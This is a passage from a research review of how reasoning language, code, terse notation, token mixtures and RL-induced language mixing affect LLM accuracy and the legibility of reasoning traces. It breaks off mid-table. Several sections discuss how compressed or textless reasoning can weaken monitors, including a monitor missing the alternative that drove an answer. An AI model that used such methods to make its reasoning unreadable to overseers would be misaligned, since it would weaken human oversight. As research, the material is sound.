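| Swahili question | 59.6% | 44.4% |

Changing only the trace to Swahili lowered the score by 10 points, while changing only the question lowered it by 35. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the Swahili gap comes from misunderstanding the question. The comparison between traces is more reliable than the comparison between questions, because faults in a translated question affect both traces equally.

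English had the highest average of any reasoning language, at 84.4%, followed by French at 83.7%. Surprisingly, scores on English questions were highest with Chinese traces (96.8%), and scores on Chinese questions were highest with Russian traces (90.8%). But on English questions, Chinese traces beat English ones by only six questions out of 250, and the highest of 11 scores is probably partly due to luck.

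Token limits explain some of the accuracy loss, at least in Telugu. With all methods combined, the 32-billion-parameter model's Telugu traces averaged 7,036 tokens under a limit of 8,000, so many must have approached or reached it. French traces averaged 1,727 tokens. But Swahili lost the most accuracy, and its traces averaged only 3,161 tokens, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

### Lack of practice or a limit of the language?

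A model that learned to reason from examples in English, or in English and Chinese, produces an unusual kind of text when it is forced to reason in another language. If such a model does worse in Swahili, it may know too little Swahili or only lack practice at long reasoning in it. An experiment that only forces the language can't distinguish these causes, let alone show that Swahili is a worse language to reason in.

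The results for s1 show that a model doesn't always need practice reasoning in a language. It had never trained on reasoning traces in French or Russian, yet forcing it to reason in those languages lowered its MGSM scores little or not at all. Its general knowledge of the languages was apparently enough for school mathematics. Practice may matter more in languages that the model knows less well. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues trained a small model that reasons in the language of the question more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, with little loss in performance. So at least part of the performance loss from forcing seems to be avoidable.

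An early version of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on the same questions in English. Because the language of the questions changed, this gap can't be attributed to the language of the reasoning trace alone. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend keeping the questions and the answer language fixed and varying only the language of the trace.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but that they sometimes make translation errors they would probably avoid by reasoning in the question's language. The measured advantage of English already includes the effect of these errors.

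### Sampling answers in several languages

If a model makes different mistakes in different languages, asking a question in several of them may produce a right answer that asking only in English would miss. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, using three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters and human translations of GPQA and MGSM in 17 languages. For each question, they collected one answer per language and checked whether at least one was right. They compared the results with those from 17 attempts at the English question and from attempts at 17 English paraphrases.

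On GPQA, the multilingual answers included a correct one about 8 percentage points more often than either set of English answers. The advantage appeared with as few as four languages and didn't require human translation or a careful choice of languages. Even when every other language in a set did worse than English, the set could beat repeated English attempts.

A user needs one answer, however, so Gao and colleagues also took a majority vote. These are the GPQA results for four answers, averaged over all sets of four:

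| Model | At least one right: English repeated | At least one right: four languages | Majority vote: English repeated | Majority vote: four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

The advantage disappears under voting. When only one or two languages lead to the right answer, wrong answers from the other languages outnumber the correct ones, and adding more languages makes this worse.

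Gao and colleagues also had each model judge its own answers. This helped only R1-Distill-Llama, whose languages they had picked using the same questions. The judges tended to favour high-resource languages even when the answer was wrong. Llama chose French answers 42% of the time when they were right and 38% when they were wrong, but it chose Swahili answers only 11% of the time when they were right and 15% when they were wrong.

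The high ceiling is also less impressive than it looks, because GPQA has four options per question. Random guessing would produce at least one right answer 68% of the time in four tries (1 − 0.75⁴) and 99% of the time in 17. Any variety in the answers tends to raise the score, including variety among mistakes. The multilingual sets scored higher than the English ones, so changing the language adds variety that paraphrasing doesn't. But Gao and colleagues translated the questions, so the extra variety may not come from the language of the reasoning trace.

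### Shorter traces in other languages

Reasoning in another language might also save tokens. Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), in *EfficientXLang*, gave three large reasoning models English mathematics problems and told them to reason in one of seven other languages but answer in English. They report that this used 20–40% fewer tokens without a loss of accuracy.

The traces were still shorter after GPT-4o translated them into English, so compact writing and a favourable tokenizer don't fully explain the savings. When Qwen3 simplified √242 in English, it factored the number, checked the result, tried factoring in another order and checked again. In Chinese, it factored the number once and stopped, which was enough for such an easy problem.

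The claim about accuracy depends on how they measured it. They sampled 16 traces per problem and estimated the chance that four of them would include at least one that was both correct and in the requested language. If c of the 16 qualify, that chance is

1 − C(16 − c, 4) / C(16, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four traces from n. A model that drops from 12 qualifying traces to 6 is only half as reliable, but this score falls only from nearly 100% to 88%.

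The paper also reports the accuracy of single traces, counting only those in the requested language. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH500, a relatively easy set, it was 74% or 75% in every language, so the savings there were almost free. On AIME 2025, they were not:

| Reasoning language | Tokens saved relative to English | Accuracy of a single trace |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 66% |
| Russian | 13% | 60% |
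| Chinese | 20% | 55% |
| Spanish | 37% | 55% |
| Arabic | 37% | 53% |
| Turkish | 32% | 50% |
| Hindi | 26% | 50% |
| Korean | 48% | 46% |

Reasoning in Korean saved the most tokens but also reduced accuracy the most. On hard problems, the shorter reasoning probably left out some useful checking. Lack of practice is a weaker explanation for the accuracy loss in Chinese, since R1's training data included a lot of Chinese.

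GPT-4o, used as a judge, usually chose the translated traces over the English ones. But Ahuja and colleagues compared only pairs in which both traces were correct, which leaves out problems where a short trace missed something. They also told GPT-4o to reward concise reasoning.

### Questions about culture

Math problems have the same answer in every language, so they may not reveal the benefits of reasoning in a native language. Knowledge of local customs could be easier to recall in the local language. English-trained reasoning doesn't seem to help much with cultural questions. Yong and colleagues found that letting s1 think longer didn't improve its answers to questions that depend on Indonesian culture. On FORK, a set of English questions about food customs around the world, longer thinking made the answers substantially worse.

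Forcing models to reason in the question's language didn't reliably help either. On Global-MMLU, reasoning in German raised s1's score on German business questions by about 3 points but lowered its score on humanities questions by nearly 5. In Bengali and Swahili, forced native-language reasoning lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average. *MET* (2026) reported a similar result for moral reasoning, where a native-language prefix lowered an untrained Qwen3-4B's score by 2.17 points on average.

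The most favourable evidence comes from *x1* (2026), whose models learn to adapt their reasoning language to the question. They did better on cultural tasks when they reasoned in the language associated with the culture. GPT-5-mini checked the cultural claims that models made in their reasoning traces to support the correct answer. The trained models made fewer such claims than the models they were built from, but a larger share were accurate. Because the trained models also had extra training, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

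Training a model to reason in a local language doesn't guarantee this benefit. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, CAT-Thinking, which always reasons in Japanese, scored 86.7% on moral scenarios from everyday life in Japan, while Swallow, the model it was built from, scored 88.3%. The gap was larger on scenarios translated from English, where CAT-Thinking scored 72.2% and Swallow 75.9%. Since the loss wasn't specific to Japanese culture, the most likely cause is the training data, which was mostly mathematics, code and logic.

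## Experiments with code, symbols and compressed notation

A model that switches from English to Korean still writes its reasoning in ordinary sentences. It could instead write a Python program, a line of algebra or a few words per step. If it performed as well that way, it wouldn't need full prose to reason, and developers could save tokens by dropping the prose.

### One problem written three ways

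Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, use a word problem about a bakery. It bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? In prose, a correct trace might read: "The bakery sold 93 + 39 = 132 loaves, so it had 200 − 132 = 68. The store returned 6, which makes 68 + 6 = 74." As a program:

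```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
left = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

And as a terse draft: 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74.

In the paper's example, a model reasoning in prose notes that the store returned 6 loaves, but wrongly subtracts them and answers 62. A reader can catch this mistake without looking at the question, because the sentence about returned loaves contradicts the subtraction that follows it. In the program, the name "returned" would expose the same mistake. The draft doesn't show what the 6 stands for, so the reader has to go back to the question.

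Another advantage is that if a computer runs the program, the answer comes from the code the reader sees, whereas a prose trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But the program doesn't show why the model chose that formula.

### Programs as reasoning

In PAL, the model writes a program and a Python interpreter runs it. With Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, the English test from which MGSM takes its problems, from 65.6% with prose reasoning to 72.0%. The gain was much larger on GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Prose reasoning scored 23.1% on this test, and programs scored 61.2%. The large numbers mostly caused errors in arithmetic rather than in reasoning. In 16 of 25 cases that the researchers examined, the prose was nearly the same as for the original problem, but the model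 got the arithmetic wrong.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reported an average gain of about 12 points from a similar method. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, Codex went from 40.4% to 64.5%, mainly because models often miscalculate with figures in the millions. Long calculations are also a problem. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is

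0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or half a percent, while a program can do all 50 in a short loop.

Later systems extended the idea beyond Python. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Logic-LM, which translates problems into formal logic for a solver, and Chain of Code, which mixes runnable code with pseudo-code that the model itself works through.

All of these comparisons change the notation and hand the calculation to a computer at the same time. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by adding a condition in which the model writes a program and then works out by itself what the program would return. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including sorting, graph problems and arithmetic:

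| What the model writes | What works out the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The model | 17.2% |
| Python | The model | 17.4% |
| Python | A Python interpreter | 48.8% |

Writing code instead of prose made a difference of 0.15 points (95% interval −0.30 to 0.61), while running the code added about 31 points. Almost all of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from the interpreter. The result doesn't show that a model can do without prose, because models that simulated running the code still described the simulated run in ordinary language.

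The tasks also favour code, because each has a known algorithm. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) compares prose and programs on visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two groups of pictures. Prose worked better for rules that depend on high-level concepts, and programs worked better for rules that need exact calculation.

### Terse drafts

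Chain of Draft is a prompt that tells the model to think step by step but to use at most five words per step. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, compared it with full prose:

| Test | Model | Accuracy, prose | Accuracy, draft | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with worked examples | GPT-4o | 95.4% | 91.1% | 79% |
| GSM8K, with worked examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 91.4% | 79% |
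| Sports questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2% | 97.3% | 92% |
| GSM8K, no examples | GPT-4o | 94.8% | 84.4% | 73% |
| GSM8K, no examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 65.5% | 70% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 52.5% | 50% |

The paper's main claim is that drafts match or beat prose with as little as 7.6% of the tokens, a figure from Claude's results on the sports questions. On GSM8K, drafts produced roughly twice as many wrong answers as prose, even with worked examples. Without examples, Claude's drafts scored only 3.6 points higher than its answers with no reasoning.

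A fixed limit per step also treats all steps as equally complex. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) raises this objection and adds that a model may make up for short steps by writing more of them.

*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) fits the notation to the question. A small classifier picks one of three styles. For a question about the currency used in Seoul, the model links concepts with arrows, as in "#Seoul → #South Korea → Won". For calculations it writes algebra, and for specialist subjects it uses the field's own abbreviations, such as STEMI for a type of heart attack. Across seven models and 15 datasets, this cut the average response from 228 tokens to 60 and lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 78.0%. In the same test, Chain of Draft used 55 tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

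Some losses were larger than the averages. With sketches, Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score fell from 72.6% to 64.7%, although Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 84.2% to 86.9%. Scores on questions that require combining several facts rose by an average of 2.6 points.

Aytes and colleagues also tested Korean, Italian and German. Sketches used about 85% fewer tokens in these languages, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +1.5 points. With at most 200 questions per language, accuracy differences this small could easily be chance, so the test can't show which languages suit the notation best.

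### Familiar and unfamiliar notation

Training data contains far more Python and algebra than five-word drafts, and much of the code and algebra appears next to explanations of the problems it solves. Xu and colleagues suspect that the shortage of drafts explains why drafting works poorly without examples and on small models, and they expect fine-tuning on drafts to help. Worked examples partly make up for the shortage, which would account for GPT-4o losing 4 points with them and 10 without.

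The Sketch-of-Thought results fit this explanation. On mathematics, where its notation is close to ordinary algebra, Sketch-of-Thought lost 2.0 points on average, while Chain of Draft lost 10.8. But Sketch-of-Thought's traces were also slightly longer, so familiarity may not be the only reason for its smaller loss.

A model's training also affects how well it reasons in code. With Program of Thoughts, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 71.6% on GSM8K, while the related text-davinci-002 scored 60.4%. Chen and colleagues think later training on text instructions weakened text-davinci-002's coding. More generally, models tend to lose accuracy when they have to reason in unfamiliar encodings.

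Training a model to reason briefly can reduce the accuracy lost to brevity. *SketchThinker-R1* (2026) trains a model that handles images and text to reason in a sketch-like style, and the trained model was more accurate than the same base model prompted to be terse. With Chain of Draft prompting, the base model scored 22.7% on a visual mathematics test, compared with 26.9% for a standard reasoning model.

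### Strict output formats

Software often needs a model's output in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores information as labelled fields. JSON is common in training data, but it is rarely used there to work through a problem. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how requiring such formats affects ten models' performance on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. They switched off the models' separate thinking phase, so any reasoning had to go inside the formatted answer.

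Six open-weight models all did worse on average with JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX than with free text. Qwen3-32B averaged 67.1% in free text. It lost 5.8 points when prompted to use a format, and 8.0 in total when software also masked every token that would break the format. Across the open-weight models, the request accounted for about 3.9 points of the loss and masking for another 1.6.

Formatting may reduce accuracy partly by making answers shorter. Formatted answers were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases, and a format was most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when it made the response much shorter or much longer. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Turning the thinking phase back on did too, although less reliably on logic puzzles.

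Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format, and they often improved on logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues can't tell what made them more robust. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points, and some answers consisted only of "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

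Other evidence suggests that format does not always have a large effect, and sometimes has none. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. The paper also finds that the same structured prompt can be harmless for a strong model and severely harmful for a weak one. This matches the difference between the small drafting models and GPT-4o, and suggests that a notation does less harm when a model has ability to spare.

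### Mixtures of tokens and reasoning without text

Even the tersest draft consists of tokens that someone can read. A model could avoid choosing tokens altogether while it thinks. Normally, its next input is the vector of the one token it has just written. In mixture-of-token reasoning, it picks several tokens and feeds in a weighted sum of their vectors:

next input = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_k e_k

Here e₁ is the vector for the first token and w₁ its weight. A model that was unsure what to do with the returned loaves could continue from 0.6 × "add" + 0.4 × "subtract", keeping both possibilities open. The model reasons this way until the end-of-thinking token becomes the most probable, then writes its answer normally.

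*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (Jain and Rappazzo, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason with mixtures of tokens. It reports gains of 5–35% over ordinary tokens on seven of ten reasoning tasks. The method also reached comparable accuracy with half as many attempts per question during training. The paper suggests the mixtures help by letting the model explore more alternatives, but it tested this mainly on one small model.

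Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds the model's last internal state directly back in as input, without converting it to tokens. This saves a lot of computation, but Xu and colleagues note that it reduced accuracy on GSM8K.

A reader can list the tokens in a mixture and their weights, but the list isn't a sentence, and different readers could connect the tokens in different ways. Coconut produces no text at all. Jain and Rappazzo acknowledge that this makes it hard to reward a model for the content of its reasoning. As a workaround, they propose drawing one token from each mixture and judging the resulting text. That text would leave out the alternatives that also influenced the next step, so a monitor reading it could miss the one that led to the answer.

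### Whether brevity and legibility conflict

Chain of Draft and Sketch-of-Thought did not test how well people could follow the traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how legibility changes when a model learns to be brief. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on science questions. When the model solved a question on every one of several attempts, they penalised the attempts longer than the median. After 200 training steps, its median trace length on one set of science prompts had fallen from 681 tokens to 230.

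An AI judge then scored each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, the two scales from Emmons and colleagues. The researchers combined them as

score = √(legibility × coverage)

so a perfectly legible trace with a coverage of 3 gets 3.46.

| | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before compression | 3.79 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Score after compression | 3.48 | 3.87 | 3.63 |
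| Accuracy before compression | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy after compression | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |

Shorter traces scored lower on every test, but the drop was small next to the 19-point loss of accuracy on AIME. The combined score can't show whether the traces became harder to read or just left out more steps.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the compressed model to write traces that are more informative about its output. They report that on GPQA this recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME it recovered 24% of the lost score. In another comparison in the paper, the retrained model scored 3.47 on GPQA and the compressed model scored 3.48, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. AIME accuracy rose only to 64.2%.

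*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts conciseness as part of legibility because long, repetitive traces tire human readers and make weaker AI overseers less effective. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that verification makes up a larger share of the steps in longer traces, and that some of this redundancy may be useful. Removing repeated checks of the same sum makes a trace easier to read, but an error could get through if the only check is removed.

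Models can also save tokens without dropping any words. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, gave three reasoning models 250 new tokens for phrases that recur in their traces, such as "Let me try", and fine-tuned the models to use them. Traces took 8.1% fewer tokens on average and remained fully readable. Accuracy fell clearly in only one of 15 comparisons, from 78.1% to 74.8%, and fine-tuning without the new tokens caused nearly the same drop. Most of the other comparisons were too noisy to rule out a loss of two points. Methods that prune the text save more tokens, between 20% and 73% by Zhao and colleagues' count, but they remove or rewrite reasoning steps.

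*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) finds that strongly compressing the text a model reads often makes the model's own reasoning longer, which cancels part of the saving.

Shortening a model's reasoning therefore makes it less legible when it removes something the reader needs, such as what the 6 stands for in the bakery problem. Removing repetition can help the reader, and giving a common phrase its own token reduces the token count without changing the text. The largest reductions usually require leaving out reasons or steps, and on hard problems the model seems to need some of those too.

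## Language mixing that arises during reinforcement learning

Reasoning models also switch languages when researchers don't force them to, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did with English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may be because the model's pretraining text was mostly in those two languages.

To test how R1's language consistency reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency kept falling during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because the reward made the traces more readable.

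Later papers often cite this loss as a sign that mixing helps models reason. The loss is weak evidence for this, since it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and appeared on only one of two benchmarks. Adding any second reward can also lower accuracy somewhat, because the model is no longer trained only to answer correctly. The reward also did not eliminate mixing, and traces still often mixed languages in R1's last training stage, especially when the prompts were in several languages.

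### How rewards for answers can favour mixing

DeepSeek's training method gives each attempt an advantage that depends on how its reward compares with those of other attempts at the same question. Suppose a model attempts a Chinese problem eight times. Four traces mix Chinese and English, and three of those reach the right answer. The other four are entirely in Chinese, and two of those are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

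mean = 5/8 = 0.625

standard deviation = √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484

advantage of a right answer = (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77

advantage of a wrong answer = (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29

The average advantage is therefore

mixed traces: (3 × 0.77 − 1 × 1.29) / 4 = +0.26

Chinese traces: (2 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29) / 4 = −0.26

The update therefore makes mixing more likely on balance.

A lead of one right answer could easily be luck. If both kinds of trace were right 62.5% of the time, the mixed ones would be ahead in 36% of such groups, behind in 36% and level in the rest. Over thousands of questions, these chance differences mostly cancel out. Training steadily pushes the model towards mixing only if mixed traces are right more often, for whatever reason.

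Now add the consistency reward at full weight. The Chinese traces each gain 1, and the mixed traces gain s, their share of Chinese words. The mean reward is then 0.75 + s for mixed traces and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for Chinese ones. Mixing pays only if 0.75 + s is greater than 1.5, so it stops paying once the mixed traces fall below 75% Chinese words:

| Share of Chinese words in mixed traces | Mean reward, mixed | Mean reward, Chinese only | Average advantage, mixed |
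|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without the consistency reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.26 |
| 90% | 1.65 | 1.50 | +0.16 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.35 | 1.50 | −0.16 |

More generally, if mixed traces are right more often by d and the consistency reward has weight λ, the break-even share is

s = 1 − d/λ

Here d is 0.25. Halving the weight lowers the break-even share to 50%, and at a weight of 0.25 even a trace entirely in English would break even. The reward is also based on the number of words in each language, not the number of switches between them, so a Chinese trace with an English term in every other sentence loses very little reward.

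Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a more general result about how far a model's language can move. They measure drift by comparing the probabilities that people and the model give to each trace z and answer y, and average this over prompts:

drift = sum of P_human(z, y) × ln[ P_human(z, y) / P_model(z, y) ] over all z and y

An answer-only reward depends on the total probability of the right answer, summed over all the traces that lead to it. A model can therefore shift probability from readable traces to equally effective unreadable ones without losing reward, so the reward doesn't limit how far the model drifts from readable traces. Fine-tuning on example traces limits this drift because it penalises the model for giving those traces too little probability.

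They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This sounds as if readable reasoning must cost accuracy, but their measure covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people get a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces that people write but answers correctly with probability p. Then

drift = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / p) + 0.4 × ln[ 0.4 / (1 − p) ]

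This is 2.1 when p is 99.9% and 4.9 when p is 99.9999%, and it keeps growing as p approaches 100%. A cap would limit accuracy here even though the wording of the traces never changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a trace full of human mistakes leads to a right answer, its words no longer mean what they used to. They also doubt that language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people mix languages too. The proof shows that answer-only rewards allow mixing, but not that they encourage it.

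### Which stage of training brings it on

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English in models from different stages of training. They used MATH500 in both languages and ignored formulas and variable names, which look the same in either. QwQ is a series of reasoning models that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5. On the Chinese problems, they found:

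| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
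| R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

On English problems, none of the reasoning models switched languages in more than 0.6% of cases, so nearly all the mixing was English appearing in Chinese traces. The Qwen models mixed a little after pretraining, less after training on curated answers, which are mostly in one language, and far more after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Li and colleagues suspect that Alibaba added a language constraint between the two QwQ releases. They call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary because these models usually went through other training too.

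Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages in fewer problems than R1 did. This conflicts with DeepSeek's account, which says the company introduced the consistency reward because R1-Zero mixed languages. Li and colleagues think the conflict may arise because they always took the most probable next token. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that choosing tokens this way makes long traces repetitive and causes results to vary a lot between versions of a model.

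The choice of measure may also explain part of the conflict. R1 switched languages about 20 times as often as R1-Zero but wrote a smaller share of its tokens in English, because most of its switches were brief and R1-Zero stayed in English longer when it switched. The consistency reward penalises the share of foreign words, so by that standard R1 was more consistent. However, both models wrote under 1% of their tokens in English, so neither mixed languages much in this test.

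To see how mixing grows, Li and colleagues examined successive versions of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in training with group-relative rewards. Its results resemble the eight-attempt example:

| Training step | Responses that mixed | Average score, mixed | Average score, unmixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
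| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | – |

Mixed responses scored higher than unmixed ones early in training, and the share of mixed responses rose. This is the most direct evidence that the reward selected for mixing, but the sample appears small. The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests only 64 responses per version. By step 1,200, the few unmixed responses were scoring higher than the mixed ones, and their average score had more than doubled since the start of training, so the model had also become better at solving problems without switching languages. The model also mixed languages surprisingly often on English questions, given that the larger R1-distilled models in the main comparison never did.

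### Blocking and steering the switches

If switching languages helps, preventing it should lower accuracy. Li and colleagues masked English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese version of MATH500, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 90.6%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, the model did better with the mask.

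Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which language the model is better in. Without a mask, it scored 87.7% on the Gaokao questions in Chinese and 84.3% in English, so switching into English moved it towards its weaker language. They acknowledge that masking itself can harm a trace, but the Gaokao result shows that it doesn't always.

Switching languages may have helped on MATH500 because it gave the model access to English, without any added benefit from alternating between two languages. On both MATH500 and AIME 2024, the model did better in nearly pure English than in Chinese mixed with English. When the MATH500 questions were in English, it scored 92.6% and almost never mixed languages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it solved 16 in English and 11 in Chinese.

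Some switches look useful in themselves. QwQ-32B-Preview often used the English word "undefined" for division by zero, which is a single token, while the usual Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". When it got stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English, though often without finding the solution.

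Li and colleagues tested individual switches by letting the model finish each problem with and without the switch. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the trace with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the trace without it did. Where a problem had too few natural switches, they forced extra ones at points where both languages were likely. For the Gaokao questions, this produced 2,670 labelled switches:

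| Effect on the answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,020 | 76% |
| Beneficial | 382 | 14% |
| Harmful | 268 | 10% |

Three quarters of the switches made no difference. The other quarter is hard to interpret, because changing any token can change the rest of a long trace. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language would probably also correct some answers and make others wrong.

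They then trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal states at a possible language switch as input and predicts the switch's effect. During generation, the software blocked natural switches that the probe classed as harmful and forced switches that it classed as beneficial. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions across five random splits of the data.

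These gains are tiny in absolute terms. A fifth of the Gaokao set is about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per split. A probe trained on MATH500 alone added no correct answers on AIME, and one trained on the Gaokao questions added one out of 30. Two thirds of the probe's interventions on the Gaokao questions promoted English, although banning English had also raised accuracy there. Both results could be real if the probe picked a few good English terms, but with so few problems, they could also be noise.

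### Harder problems, distilled models and preferred scripts

Chinese and English are both strong languages for these models. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied a wider set of 15 languages, using exam questions and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles have two to eight characters, giving seven levels of difficulty. The researchers ran a language detector on each line of a trace and measured mixing by the entropy of the languages across lines. Entropy is zero when every line is in the same language, so an English trace for an Arabic question counts as unmixed. They averaged each language's share of lines over a set of questions before computing entropy, so it can be high even when no single trace mixes languages. A model that wrote half of its traces in French and half in English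 would score the same as one that switched between the two languages halfway through each trace.

Mixing by this measure was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it mostly rose with difficulty. In R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Entropy was also higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities, even though accuracy was similar. Lines full of symbols are hard for a language detector to classify, so some of that difference may be measurement error.

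Models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs mixed languages more than the models they were built from. Average entropy on the puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.10 to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 0.17 to 0.26 for Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's training examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which would shift traces in other languages towards those two.

Wang and colleagues also restricted the trace to particular scripts by masking all others. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, allowing only Latin letters or only Chinese characters raised accuracy considerably. With Latin letters, models solved between 44% and 115% more Hindi puzzles, depending on the model. Restricting the trace to the question's own script gave the worst results for these three languages, but for English, French and Chinese it did about as well as no restriction.

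These gains came from choosing a strong language. Letting a trace use both Latin letters and Chinese characters gave no better results than restricting it to one of them. This counts against the idea that switching between languages is valuable in itself, although a Latin-only trace can still mix English with French or Spanish.

To look for an internal cause, the researchers used the logit lens to find the script of the most likely word at each layer. For Hindi questions, Latin script dominated until the last layers of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and it dominated more as the puzzles got harder. The written traces also used more Latin script on harder puzzles. For Arabic and Hindi questions in three models, the correlation between a script's share inside the model and its share in the trace ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1 across the seven difficulty levels.

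Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because the last layers determine which token the model writes. Each correlation also rests on only seven points, and almost any two quantities that grow with difficulty will be correlated. The lens is also biased towards English. The result fits the view that models mix in English because their internal processing favours it, but it doesn't establish the direction of causation.

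### Reverting to the dominant language

Language mixing can progress until the original language disappears from the reasoning trace. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term "cross-lingual collapse" for a trace that reverts to the language that dominated pretraining as accuracy rises during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The study translated the GSM8K grade-school math problems into five languages and trained small models on one language at a time, rewarding only correct answers.

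In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-3B trained on Ukrainian problems. Between about steps 100 and 250, Ukrainian words almost vanished from its traces, English took over, and accuracy jumped. Other combinations of model and language turned out differently:

| Model | Question language | Accuracy, before → after | Trace words in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
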